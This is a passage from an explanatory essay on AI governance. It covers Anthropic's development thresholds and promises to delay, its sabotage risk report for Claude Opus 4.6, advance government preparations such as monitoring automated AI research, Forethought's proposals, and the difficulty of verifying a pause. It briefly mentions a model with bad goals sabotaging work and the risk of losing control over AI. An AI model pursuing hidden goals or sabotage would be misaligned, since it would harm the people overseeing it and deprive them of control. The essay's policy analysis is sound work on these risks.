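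Crossing the threshold would not automatically stop development. Anthropic's plans for that stage include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI would search for problems, and systematic tests of how its models behave. It also promises to delay development if necessary in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it would delay until it could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risks or until it lost the lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it would delay until its own safeguards matched theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, although Anthropic says it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

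Before the February rewrite, Anthropic had a lower threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to identify the main risks from a model with bad goals and explain how it had reduced them. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. So it published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This seems a sensible response when a test becomes less reliable, because the precaution no longer depends on proof that the model is dangerous.

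Zvi Mowshowitz no longer takes the thresholds AI companies set for their models literally. He expects a company to change or otherwise ignore a threshold if the model that crosses it seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed one even if it technically hasn't. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants them to require much stronger reasons for changing a rule when a model is about to break it, and to accept some real disadvantages from following a rule even when it seems foolish. Otherwise the rule would have little effect on what the company decides.

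### Preparing now and acting on evidence

Another option is to make limited preparations now that shorten the response time after a warning. In the earlier example, suppose that spending 1 on draft laws, trained inspectors and emergency plans made 95% of warnings usable instead of 50%. The average cost would be 1 plus 2.4, or 3.4, compared with 5 for preparing fully and 10.9 for just waiting.

Chan and colleagues similarly recommend that governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. For example, governments could have rules ready that limit how much AI abilities may increase within a given period, or that let companies continue only if they closely monitor their automated research. Governments could also work out with data centre operators how to pause particular AI research workloads. They could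 run war games and write emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI.

The paper acknowledges that governments could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing down every company except a favoured one. Slowing AI would also delay its benefits, such as new medical treatments. The approach also depends on there being a signal. If half of all explosions gave no sign, even perfect readiness would provide a usable warning in at most half of cases. Spending 1 and then waiting would then cost 11.9, so preparing fully now would be the better choice.

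Forethought's proposals depend less on a warning, because many of them would already be in effect when an explosion began. It wants countries to spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democracies, so that no one can easily seize control. It recommends removing bureaucratic obstacles to governments' use of AI, and building AI tools that help people negotiate and make decisions. Some proposals can't wait for better AI. An agreement to share power, for example, has to come before the explosion, presumably because whoever gained the most power would have little reason to sign one afterwards.

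Forethought concedes that superintelligent AI could solve some of the problems, so some early work may be unnecessary. Other early work could do harm. Forethought wants people to start designing laws on the rights of digital beings, but warns that society could easily make grave mistakes about them, since nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious. Forethought also favours spreading control of advanced AI across many companies and countries to protect against tyranny, but this could make AI harder to stop, because more of them would have to agree.

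### The option of a pause

In *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI to give society and safety research time to catch up. The company expects it would pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. For now this commits Anthropic to very little, because nobody has a way to verify such a pause.

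Anthropic itself raises the main objections. Companies can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and the chips have many other uses. Companies would also be strongly tempted to cheat, because one that secretly continued while the others paused could take the lead. Countries have learned to verify arms treaties, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but building the infrastructure and trust took decades, and Anthropic doesn't think there is that much time.

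The participants would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic's difficulty in defining a threshold for itself suggests that rival companies and governments would find such an agreement very hard to reach. They could avoid some of the difficulty by pausing on a fixed date, but then they would give up months of progress without evidence that an explosion was near.

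One company could pause immediately without an agreement. Anthropic thinks this would achieve much less than an agreed pause, because it would mainly change who was in front. A leading company could still use its lead to work on safety, as Anthropic's policy promises in some circumstances. But in 2025 the lead was two months at most, and a company with that lead could not pause for longer and stay ahead.
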